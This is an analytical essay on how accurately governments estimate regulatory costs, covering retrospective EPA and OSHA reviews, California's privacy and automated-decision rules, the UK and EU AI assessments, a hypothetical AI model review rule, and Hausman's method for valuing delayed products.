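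Scrubbers, which strip sulphur from exhaust gas, worked better than analysts had assumed. They removed about 95 percent of the sulphur instead of 80 to 85 percent, and ran about 95 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. Engineers also found that some old boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, not the 5 percent originally estimated. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal east. That and other developments unrelated to the law would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

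However, the gap between $1,500 and $150 is weak evidence of how well the government estimated costs. The $1,500 was the top of the industry's range, and EPA had made its own estimates. The price of an allowance reflects the cost of cutting one more ton, which can be low even when the whole programme is expensive. The price was lower because utilities had already paid for large scrubbers and some had cut emissions more than required and saved the spare allowances.

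Two studies of total spending estimated the cost in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million a year, compared with an EPA forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, conclude from these studies that EPA's estimate of the total was relatively accurate for the early years, but its estimate of the cost per ton was probably too high.

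Two reviews reached opposite conclusions about the cost estimates for the programme's second phase. In 1999 Harrington and colleagues concluded that they were too high, relying on models because the phase had not started. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, concluded that they were too low. He relied on a study of compliance in 2002 by Ron Chan and colleagues, who found that almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest method of compliance, partly because of state politics. Their benchmark was a model in which every utility picks the cheapest option. The sulphur dioxide programme can therefore support a claim that costs were a tenth of the forecast, that the forecast was about right, or that it was too low, depending on which forecast, cost and years are used.

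### Later reviews

Morgenstern, who also worked on the 1999 comparison, published a paper in 2018 summarizing nine new case studies that Resources for the Future commissioned. They include 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Of the 12 cost forecasts, 10 were too high, 2 were too low and none were accurate, meaning within 25 percent of the outcome. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, 10 were too high, 6 were too low and 6 were accurate. He calls this a slight tendency to overestimate both.

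The ten overestimates among the twelve cases come from only three studies. Five are energy standards for household appliances, four are results from one water loan programme in four states, and one is a rule protecting wildlife habitat. The two underestimates are the second phase of the sulphur dioxide programme and a requirement to blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel. Counting each programme once gives three overestimates and two underestimates, which is only a slight tendency. The appliance study also attributed to the standards every technical advance that the forecasters had missed, whatever its cause. Its quality measures came largely from laboratory tests, which missed the mould in front-loading washing machines that later led to a class-action settlement.

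Fraas and colleagues used stricter criteria, keeping 28 peer-reviewed studies from an initial 52 papers. These covered 13 EPA rules, though 11 of the studies were about sulphur dioxide alone. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways that differed from EPA's forecast. For instance, EPA had expected most car plants to install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust air, but car makers changed the chemistry of their paint instead. The abstract's "nearly 70 percent" matches the nine rules for which the economists could suggest a reason for the difference.

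A wrong guess about the method does not show whether the cost estimate was too high or too low. Fraas and colleagues could judge EPA's total cost estimates for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated two of them, the car paint rule and a rule on pulp and paper mills whose capital costs were 55 percent lower than forecast. The third was the sulphur dioxide programme. On unit costs, they found four likely overestimates and two likely underestimates, often for only some of the firms. Based on fuel prices, EPA also appeared to have underestimated the cost of two more rules. They declined to say whether EPA's estimates generally run high or low. Their journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), covers the same 28 studies.

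In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) summarises three other reviews. The White House budget office compared estimates for 40 federal rules in 2005. In 2006, MacLeod and colleagues looked at eight British rules, and Oosterhuis and colleagues looked at five European ones.

| Review | Cost estimates judged | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
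| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some cases more than once. Nine of the budget office's cases came from Harrington and colleagues, and the sulphur dioxide programme appears in at least three rows. Overestimates outnumber underestimates in every row, though the largest sample is the most evenly split.

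Sam Batkins tried to argue the opposite in a 2016 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He concluded that agencies tend to inflate benefits and understate costs, though he wanted more evidence before calling the failure pervasive. His evidence on benefits is strong. Researchers who examined six OSHA rules found that the agency had overestimated how many lives each would save. It expected a scaffolding standard to prevent about 42 deaths a year, but the annual toll fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

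However, his article does not compare any forecast of compliance spending with what was actually spent. He quotes the benefit counts from the project Morgenstern summarised, but not its finding that 10 of 12 cost forecasts were too high. He also points out that air conditioner sales fell by 26 percent after a new energy standard, while the government had forecast a 2 percent fall. The larger fall reduced the benefits, but it also reduced what buyers spent on the more expensive machines.

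### Whether "usually too high" means biased

Simpson, then an economist at EPA, accepted that most estimates are too high but argued that this does not show bias. An unbiased estimate is right on average, and a few very costly outcomes can raise the average well above the typical cost. Suppose the review rule has a 90% chance of costing $140 million a year and a 10% chance of costing $740 million, perhaps because reviewers turn out to be scarce. The expected cost is $200 million. If an agency published that figure, its estimate would be unbiased, but researchers would find it too high 90% of the time.

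Costs may well follow this pattern, because a total cost is a product of uncertain numbers. If the unit cost and the number of units are each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, about 60 percent of totals lie below the average. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally find none, making the rule extremely expensive.

Simpson also objected to averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost. If the review rule is equally likely to cost $100 million or $300 million, and the agency forecasts $200 million, the ratio is 2 in one case and 0.67 in the other, for an average of 1.33. The agency appears to overestimate costs by a third, even though its forecast is exactly right on average.

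Simpson proposed a fairer test of whether cost forecasts are biased. If they are unbiased, a line fitted to the pairs of forecast and actual costs should start at zero and have a slope of one. Only 18 rules had usable figures for both, including eight from the Netherlands and one from EPA. The slope was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.08, so he could not reject the hypothesis that forecasts are unbiased.

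This result is weaker than it may sound, because with only 18 rules the data fit any slope from about 0.77 to 1.13, a range that includes a tendency to overestimate costs by a fifth. Simpson also warns that the 18 are a convenience sample, and that agencies may have analysed them more carefully than others. His theory about rare disasters implies that the few underestimates should be large, but the only two rules whose total costs Harrington and colleagues found to be underestimated were small, and overestimates were more common among large rules. However, a sample of two dozen could easily miss a disaster that affects one rule in fifty.

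The renewable fuel requirement comes closest to such a disaster. Fuel suppliers had to hold credits to prove they had blended enough renewable fuel, and the price of a credit gives an upper limit on what the rule added to the price of fuel. In 2013 and 2014, credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 percent, although speculation probably explains part of the spike. EPA had counted on large volumes of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which producers never made at commercial scale.

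Simpson's most useful finding is that the ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.2 to 11.2 across the 18 rules he studied. If the $200 million estimate for the review rule were off by the same margins, the true cost could be from $18 million to $970 million a year.

### Why the estimates miss

People most often explain overestimates by saying that regulators fail to foresee new technology. In 1986 no manufacturer could produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it in place of an ozone-damaging chemical. Plastics makers complied with OSHA's vinyl chloride standard for 20 to 25 percent of the predicted cost, thanks partly to a process that reached the market within a year. American regulators once set a limit on a chemical residue in cattle after hearing that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers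 changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

Agencies miss such changes partly because many statutes require them to show that firms can comply using technology that is already available, so they estimate costs on that basis. Estimates can also improve once firms have had time to look for substitutes. A 1986 estimate of the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals was too high, but EPA's 1988 estimate, made after firms had spent two years searching hard for substitutes, was about right. If the rule had taken effect immediately, it might have cost close to the first estimate.

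Forecasters can also expect too much of new technology. OSHA envisaged new smelting processes when it wrote its lead standard, but the only American smelter to use one went bankrupt in the 1980s. Forecasters also overestimated renewable fuel technology, on a much larger scale. An AI rule could cost less or more than forecast. Developers might automate most of the testing behind the $20 million, or the review might depend on methods for detecting dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet made reliable. New technology could not shorten a six-month wait set by law.

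Fraas and colleagues found baseline errors in eight of the 13 rules, making them the most common problem, and technology errors in six. EPA underestimated how much car makers had already changed their paint, and some plants it expected to regulate closed for unrelated reasons. Morgenstern found that agencies often relied on old information about what firms were already doing, which inflated estimates of both costs and benefits. Baseline errors can also make agencies underestimate costs. For the renewable fuel rule, EPA assumed that petrol would cost nearly twice as much per gallon as ethanol in 2022 and counted large savings from the switch. The two prices stayed close together, so most of those savings never occurred.

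Engineering estimates have a related weakness, because they assume that firms will add new equipment and otherwise carry on as before. EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a new standard over ten years, based on how often they had rebuilt them in the past. The railways rebuilt only 6 percent, and may have put off rebuilds to avoid the expense. Some paper mills made less bleached paper to avoid needing equipment to treat the bleaching waste. Developers under the review rule could likewise hold back several improvements for one release, or try to pass off a new model as an update to an old one. The agency's $200 million estimate would then look too high, and users would wait longer for improvements, a delay that no compliance budget would record.

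When firms break a rule, its measured cost also falls, as happened with coke ovens. This is one reason to distrust a low cost figure from a study that did not check compliance.

Some overestimates are deliberate. EPA's office for industrial water pollution routinely estimated an upper limit, since a figure that proves too low can embarrass an agency or weaken it in court. Others come from the firms that supply the data. A company's analyst who is asked what a proposed rule would cost will often quote catalogue prices for equipment, because it makes little sense to design a cheaper solution for a rule that may never take effect. Firms also have a motive to exaggerate. In 1997, Hart Hodges compared industry forecasts with later costs for 12 rules. Every forecast was too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

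Public comment corrects underestimates more reliably than overestimates, because firms complain loudly when an estimate is far too low, but nobody has the same incentive to object when it is far too high. Harrington and colleagues think that OSHA would probably have caught the mistake in its formaldehyde analysis, which overlooked an important substitute, if the mistake had made the rule look cheap. Agencies also soften rules late in the process, sometimes days before publication, and often leave the old estimate in place. A 1997 study found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined, though the evidence that agencies fail to update their estimates is only anecdotal.

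These pressures are absent when a government spends its own money, which may be why public works are notorious for cost overruns. An agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has a reason to publicize its true cost. Under an AI rule, if private reviewers charge developers, the developers will contest a low estimate. If a new public laboratory carries out the reviews, that part of the cost is more likely to exceed its estimate, as happens with stadiums and railway lines.

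### A correction factor for AI rules

Simpson thought it premature to revise cost estimates downwards, and later evidence has not made the case for doing so much stronger. An analyst who believes agencies usually overestimate might, for example, halve every official cost, which would lower the review rule's estimated cost from $200 million to $100 million a year.

The main problem with scaling down cost estimates by a fraction is that federal agencies' totals were too high largely because their rules achieved less than forecast. The agencies were about as likely to underestimate unit costs as to overestimate them. An analyst who halves the cost because a rule may achieve less should also halve the protection, which leaves the ratio of benefits to costs unchanged. Halving only the cost would make almost any rule look better than the record justifies, especially since OSHA's forecasts of lives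 saved and several of EPA's forecasts of pollution removed were also too high.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of cases. None of the rules that Harrington, Morgenstern, Fraas and their colleagues studied concerns software, data or AI. Researchers chose rules for which data existed, which favoured power stations and permit markets. They could study only rules that took effect, so the evidence leaves out any rule that an agency dropped because it wrongly thought the cost too high. For AI, the little evidence available so far suggests that official estimates may be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that language models predicted much higher compliance costs than official sources did. But the post compares forecasts with each other, not with actual costs, so it cannot justify an upward correction either.

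Most importantly, the comparisons cover direct spending by regulated firms and leave out indirect costs such as lost innovation. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* (Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang, 2024) finds that social costs and benefits are still much harder to assess than what firms spend, mostly because researchers have no standard way of describing the world without the rule. A factor drawn from compliance budgets reflects errors in estimating equipment costs, so it has no bearing on the value of a delayed model, which no one has measured. If that value is large, the factor would also have little effect on the overall result. Halving the review rule's compliance cost saves $100 million a year, while each year's new models add $8 billion to annual value.

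The record supports adjusting estimates for specific, known faults. If the $20 million is the top of a range that developers supplied, the analyst can ask for a best estimate and report both. If some developers already commission outside reviews, the baseline should include those reviews, which will lower both the estimated cost and the estimated protection. If the final rule exempts small developers, the analyst has to recalculate the total. Critics can check the reason for each of these adjustments, unlike a general discount.

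The remaining uncertainty needs a wide range. Agencies often test their results against a cost 25 percent higher or lower, which would give $150 million to $250 million for the review rule. In the 1999 comparison, only 5 of the 19 total cost estimates that researchers could judge were accurate to within roughly that margin. A range from half to double the estimate, $100 million to $400 million, is closer to the accuracy agencies have achieved, though the costs of some rules would fall outside it too. The analyst should vary the cost per release and the number of releases separately, because a change in the number of releases also changes how much harm the rule prevents.

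## Compliance cost estimates for AI rules

Officials estimate the compliance cost of an AI rule by listing the tasks it imposes, estimating the hours each takes, and multiplying those hours by an hourly wage and the number of firms covered. They then add the cost of anything firms must buy, such as audits and testing tools. When California proposed that every mobile app should contain a link to the firm's privacy policy, its analysts started with 52,326 firms. They assumed that 43 percent had an app and that 65 percent of those apps lacked the link. They allowed half an hour of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour for each missing link, which gave a total of $666,467. The wage came from a state survey, but the number of firms and the half hour were estimates.

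### California's $3.5 billion

The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed the link as a tiny part of a package. The package also included yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments before certain uses of personal data, and a right for consumers to opt out of automated decisions. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

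| Part of the package | Firms covered | Cost per firm | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | Up to 52,326 | Varies by task | $369 million |
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375 to $362,500 | $2.05 billion |
| Risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million |
| Automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | $21,874 to $32,810 | $835 million |
| Total | | | $3.5 billion |

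The analysts assumed that audits, risk assessments and automated-decision duties would cost 15 to 30 percent as much in each later year as in the first. Each later year would then cost roughly $460 million to $930 million. The ten-year average, which includes the more expensive first year, is about $1 billion a year.

Audits make up about 60 percent of the first-year total, and firms would have to complete them whether or not they used AI. Quoting $3.5 billion as the cost of California's AI rules therefore overstates it by a factor of three or four.

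The cost estimate depends heavily on the number of firms covered, which the analysts had to estimate because they had no list. Private companies do not publish their revenue, so the analysts inferred it from payroll data and estimated that 24,667 firms exceed the law's threshold of about $28 million a year. Smaller firms are covered if they buy, sell or share the personal information of 100,000 people or households. The analysts picked industries where this seemed plausible and counted every smaller firm in them, which added 27,659. Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates the number. If firms with fewer than five employees never handled that much data, the second group would shrink by about four-fifths. That would reduce the first-year total by roughly $600 million, all of it from costs other than audits.

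The analysts had even less data for automated decisions. They had none on how many covered firms let software make important decisions about people, so they tried 25, 50 and 100 percent. Based on their own understanding of the rules, they also assumed that compliance would take four to six hours a day for 60 working days. The resulting cost estimates range from $286 million to $1.7 billion. The published figure of $835 million is an average across the scenarios, and it assumes the same hours for a four-person data firm as for a bank.

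For audits, Behnke and colleagues instead varied the discount for firms that already check their security against a recognised standard, which would make the new audit cheaper. As the discount ranged from 10 to 50 percent, the audit total moved only between $1.97 billion and $2.13 billion, because few of the firms that account for most of the cost use such a standard. A test like this makes an estimate look more robust than it is. Varying the 750 hours assumed for an audit at a firm with revenue below $100 million would have been more useful, since those firms account for half of the audit cost.

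### Objections from two directions

California's finance department reviews these assessments before an agency proposes a major rule. The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted the method in general and did not question the firm counts or hours, but it objected to what happened after the analysts entered the $3.5 billion into a model of the state economy.

From that cost, the model projected a $31 billion fall in investment in 2027 and 98,000 fewer jobs. By 2036, it projected investment $257 billion, or nearly 36 percent, higher than without the rules. The department asked why privacy rules would change investment so much in either direction. It also noticed that the assessment described a $6 billion rise in tax revenue as 0.3 percent, which implies that the state collects about $2 trillion a year. The true share would be 2 to 3 percent. The department wanted job losses broken down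 by industry because the rules would most affect well-paid work in information and professional services.

These serious complaints concern the one part of the assessment that tried to capture indirect costs. The later boom comes from avoided cybercrime, which the agency had forecast using the wrong growth rate. The $31 billion is only a modelled reaction of investment to lower profits, not a measure of lost innovation.

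Genest and Williams, of Capitol Matrix Consulting, challenged the direct cost estimates instead. They argued that the hourly rates left out benefits such as health insurance and pensions, and that raising pay rates by 30 percent would add more than $1 billion. The rates do leave out benefits, but including them would add only about $725 million. For the increase to exceed $1 billion, the fees that larger firms pay to outside auditors would also have to be 30 percent too low, and the consultants say only that those fees appear low.

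They also objected that the 52,326 firms include only businesses with a physical presence in California, although tens of thousands of others sell to Californians and would have to comply. Counting those firms could add several billion dollars to the first-year cost. Behnke and colleagues left them out because state law calls for estimates of the effect on California businesses. That reading is defensible for a state report, but it means the $3.5 billion is not the full cost of the rules. Californians would also bear some of the omitted cost if outside firms raised prices or stopped selling in the state.

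The consultants' best point is that the assessment includes the cost of the software that lets a customer refuse an automated decision, but not the cost of having a person make the decision instead. The consultants did not estimate the second cost. Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, 2 percent of applicants opt out, and each case takes a compliance officer half an hour at the assessment's wage of $42.67. The lender would spend about $427,000 a year, at least 13 times the total first-year estimate for a firm. Under the draft, firms could avoid some opt-outs by letting people appeal to a human, though appeals take staff time too.

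CalChamber's consultants were nearly right in their complaint about innovation. The assessment has three sentences on the subject, all about firms responding to restrictions by investing in new products. The analysts did not quantify this effect or consider innovation that a rule might prevent. CalChamber called the economic analysis "paper-thin".

### Half the cost after narrowing

In May 2025 the agency cut the rules back. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the changes were projected to save about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64 percent, and to cut the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83 percent. That would leave a first-year cost of around $1.2 billion, including about $140 million for automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity,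 and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency's ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

Part of the saving came from dropping the draft's requirement that firms flag any personal data whose accuracy a customer disputed. The analysts had estimated that this would cost $50 million, or ten and a half hours of a developer's time at every covered firm. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records the deletion. The agency also phased in the audits between January 2027 and April 2030. A phase-in moves spending to later years as well as reducing it, which is probably why the first-year cost fell by more than the ten-year cost. The ten-year figure is therefore the better measure of what the changes saved.

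The agency also gave up some protection. Consumer Watchdog reports that many industry groups came to support the rules, while the non-profit TechEquity said they had become "weaker and weaker". TechEquity gave the example of an insurer that uses software to analyse claims and might escape the rules by having doctors approve the results. A full comparison of the two drafts would estimate the value of the lost protection as well as the $4.9 billion saved.

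By contrast, the agency's estimate of benefits rose. The Department of Finance summarised the original proposal as saving an average of $18.6 billion a year in avoided crime, or $186 billion over ten years. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* gives a figure of $282 billion for the narrower final rules. A narrower rule should not prevent more crime, so the increase more likely comes from the forecast, perhaps because a later ten-year window includes more years of fast growth in crime.

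### The British assessment of 2023

British officials used the same kind of multiplication on a much larger group of firms and reached much smaller totals. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three ways to regulate AI over ten years. Under Option 1, existing regulators would apply a set of principles voluntarily. Under Option 2, the government's preference, they would have a legal duty to take account of those principles. Under Option 3, a new central regulator would impose requirements like those in the EU's AI Act.

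| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3,269 AI businesses that act | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of 431,671 AI-using businesses that act | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Cost to business per year | £18.4 million | £29.7 million | £834.3 million |
| Total cost, present value | £203.4 million | £387.0 million | £7,566.7 million |
| Total benefit, present value | £35.9 million | £35.9 million | £56.7 million |
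| Net present value | −£167.6 million | −£351.1 million | −£7,510.1 million |

Officials presented the percentages in the first two rows as assumptions. They made an equally important assumption for Options 1 and 2, setting each AI business's compliance cost at 10 percent of its cost under Option 3. They also assumed that a business that only uses AI would pay half as much as one that makes it. The gap between Options 2 and 3 therefore comes largely from an assumed tenfold difference in cost per firm, multiplied by a nearly fourfold difference in the number of firms.

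Under Option 2, about 43,000 AI-using businesses would act to comply, compared with about 2,600 AI businesses. Even at half the cost per business, AI-using businesses would bear roughly nine-tenths of the total compliance cost. If 20 percent of all AI-using businesses acted instead of 10 percent, the total would nearly double.

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that built the model behind the assessment, looked beyond staff time and modelled the profits firms lose when a rule bans a product, the extra sales if customers trust AI more, and the effect of regulatory uncertainty on investors. This is closer to a full account of forgone benefits than anything in the Californian assessment. The department's summary gives monetary estimates for lost profits and trust, but describes the effects on innovation and investment only in words.

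A compliance cost estimate also leaves out what customers lose when a rule keeps a product from them. If a rule banned the transcription tool, an analyst who counted only the seller's lost profit would miss two-thirds of the loss.

The benefit estimates are even less complete. Officials gave a money value only to the demand created by greater trust, and not to the harm that regulation would prevent, although that was a main reason for regulating. The −£351.1 million for Option 2 therefore includes the measured costs but only a small part of the benefits, so it cannot show that the option was a bad idea. Likewise, the −£7.5 billion does not settle the case against Option 3, though it does show how much harm that option would have to prevent to break even.

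The baseline is also out of date. It assumes the EU would adopt its AI Act as drafted in April 2021, but legislators later added specific duties for general-purpose models, and many of the duties in the draft are still not in force.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission estimated the cost of complying with its AI Act per system, not per firm. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000 to develop, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated that businesses using such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff to oversee it.

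These figures drew on work the Commission had ordered from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that meeting the Act's main requirements would cost about €29,000 for the same system, or 17 percent of its development cost. The Commission's lower figure counts human oversight separately, as a cost to users, and allows for work that careful developers would do anyway.

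Mueller (2021) used the study to reach a far more alarming result in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent, and that a small business deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 to comply.

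Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had worked on the CEPS study, answered him in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act*. They said the 17 percent overhead applied only to high-risk systems, and only to developers who were doing none of the required work already. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. If 10 percent of all AI spending went to such systems, a 17 percent overhead on them would equal 1.7 percent of the total.

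The €400,000 figure came about in a similar way. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with no quality management system (written procedures for checking its own products) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Adding the top of that range to a year's upkeep gives about €400,000. A small firm starting from nothing could face that bill, but it is a poor guide to what a typical firm would pay. CEPS had the stronger argument here, though the Commission's own figure depends just as heavily on the share of systems that count as high-risk. Regulators will decide that share partly through guidance that did not exist in 2021.

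### What the Digital Omnibus saves

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission pitched the package as saving €5 billion by 2029. The package also covers privacy law, cookie rules and data sharing, so the €5 billion is not the saving from changing the AI Act, nor is it evidence of what the Act costs.

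The Digital Omnibus on AI became law in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament passed it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. That was less than a week before the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply, on 2 August. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

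Postponing a rule saves less than it seems to, because developers still pay the one-off costs later. If a developer pays a one-off cost of €10,000 16 months later, the saving at a 3 percent discount rate is about €390. The delay fully removes only yearly costs, such as staff to oversee a system, and it removes the protection for the same period. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels mostly gained time.

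Some changes permanently remove work. For instance, AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. Other changes add duties, including a ban on apps that produce nude images of real people. Any estimate of savings from the AI part should separate spending that firms avoid from spending they defer.

### Rules on frontier developers

The figures from California, Britain and Brussels mostly concern ordinary firms that use or sell AI. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier developers, are so few that an agency can count them without a statistical model. The uncertainty in estimating the cost of rules on these companies is in how much work each one has to do.

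| Rule | Who pays | Estimated cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, original draft | 52,326 firms | $3.5 billion in year one | $66,000 per firm |
| UK, Option 2 | About 45,800 firms | £29.7 million a year | £650 per firm |
| UK, Option 3 | About 175,900 firms | £834.3 million a year | £4,700 per firm |
| The review rule (invented) | Developers of 10 models | $200 million a year | $20 million per release |

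Fewer official estimates exist for rules of this last kind, partly because of how governments make them. California's legislature passed SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, so the state's procedure for assessing agency rules did not apply. The language-model forecasts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* cannot replace an official estimate.

An agency pricing the review rule would have to build its $20 million from parts. With invented figures, it might look like this:

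| Input | Calculation | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 50 people × 1,000 hours × $150 | $7.5 million |
| Independent reviewers | 20 people × 1,000 hours × $300 | $6 million |
| Computing power for tests | | $5 million |
| Secure access, records and legal work | | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $20 million |

If both teams needed twice as many hours, the cost would rise to $33.5 million. The estimate also depends on the wage. At California's $91.14 an hour for a software developer, the first line would fall to $4.6 million, but people who understand a new model well enough to help test it can earn several times that. At $500 an hour, the line would be $25 million and the total $37.5 million. An official wage table is a reasonable source for the pay of someone who adds a link to an app, but not for that of a scarce specialist, whose work on the review also takes time away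 from the developer's next model.

Even the highest of these figures gives $375 million a year, while each year's new models add $8 billion to annual value.

### What firms have paid so far

Most of the duties priced here have not begun, so there is little actual spending yet to check the estimates against. California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the automated-decision duties start on 1 January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). The first audits come after that. In Britain, the government began by asking regulators to apply its principles without legally requiring them to, so the cost estimate for Option 2 is also untested.

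The best early evidence may come from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These duties include documentation for every provider and safety testing for the most capable models, and they resemble the review rule more closely than anything in the 2021 estimates. Several developers were already publishing safety evaluations voluntarily, so a researcher would need each developer's spending on testing from before August 2025 to estimate what the duties added.

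Europe's high-risk rules have probably produced costs too, although they do not yet apply. Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline had to hire staff and write documentation before anyone knew it would be postponed. Any estimate of the Act's cost should include that spending despite the postponement.

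## Valuing a known product that arrives late

Even under the highest assumptions so far, developers would spend less than $0.4 billion a year complying with the review rule. That figure excludes the benefits their users would lose while waiting for each new model. Economists have estimated this kind of loss for products that regulators held back and later allowed, using sales after launch to infer what buyers had been missing.

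### A ban as a very high price

In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the MIT economist Jerry Hausman treated a product that nobody can buy as if it were on sale at a price so high that nobody would buy it. John Hicks suggested the idea in 1940, and economists call the lowest such price the virtual price. When the product goes on sale, its price in effect drops from the virtual price to the actual one, and buyers gain the consumer surplus from that drop. If the product is delayed, they lose that surplus for as long as the delay lasts.

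The calculation needs two numbers, the product's yearly revenue and its price elasticity, which is the percentage of sales the seller loses when the price rises by 1 percent. Take a product with revenue of $1 billion and an elasticity of 2. If sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, a 50 percent increase would drive away every customer. The keenest customer would therefore have paid 50 percent more than the actual price, the least keen would have paid no more than the price, and the average customer would have paid 25 percent more. Consumer surplus is 25 percent of revenue, or $0.25 billion a year. The general formula is:

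consumer surplus = 0.5 × revenue ÷ elasticity

A three-year delay loses $0.75 billion before discounting. If each year's loss falls at the end of the year, the total is worth $0.71 billion today at a 3 percent discount rate and $0.66 billion at 7 percent.

Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, recommends the straight line as a cautious lower bound, because most products have a few customers who would pay far more than the line allows. The usual alternative is to assume that the elasticity is the same at every price. Surplus is then revenue divided by the elasticity minus one, and the answer is much larger:

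| Price elasticity | Yearly surplus, straight line | Yearly surplus, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.00 billion | No finite answer |
| 1.6 | $0.31 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 2 | $0.25 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 4 | $0.13 billion | $0.33 billion |

Both columns start from the same $1 billion of sales and differ only in the assumption about how customers would behave at prices no seller has ever charged.

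The straight line is not always a lower bound. If a rival sells something equally good for slightly more, most customers would switch as soon as the price passed the rival's, long before it reached the virtual price on the line. Hausman expected this to be rare for new branded products, but it may be common for AI models, since people waiting for one developer's model can often use another's.

The formula also leaves out the seller's profit. Under the same assumptions, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit earns revenue divided by elasticity, here $0.5 billion a year before development costs, which is twice what its customers gain. Some of this profit would have come from rivals' sales, so not all of it counts as a loss to society.

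### Voice mail and mobile phones

One of Hausman's two examples was voice mail run by the phone company. In 1981 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer it as part of local phone service. The FCC refused, fearing that AT&T would subsidise the new service from its regulated one. A court order that broke up AT&T then barred the new local companies from offering voice mail, and they did not start until 1990. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in one place, counting from AT&T's first proposal in the late 1970s, and at five to seven years in another.

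He used voice mail prices and subscriptions in 18 states from 1991 to 1994 to estimate a demand elasticity of 1.61. Assuming that elasticity is constant, voice mail was worth $1.27 billion to its users in 1994. A straight-line demand curve gives about $480 million a year. In that calculation, the virtual price was about $13 a month and the actual price was $8, so the average customer gained half the difference, or $2.50 a month, and there were 16 million customers in 1996. Because the $1.27 billion is for an earlier year with fewer customers, the gap between the two methods is larger than these figures suggest.

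Hausman estimated the loss from the delay of voice mail at $1.27 billion for 1988, using 1994 prices and sales, or $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion if the price had been 50 percent higher. Multiplying $1.27 billion by ten years would overstate the total loss, since early voice mail would have cost more and people would have taken time to adopt it.

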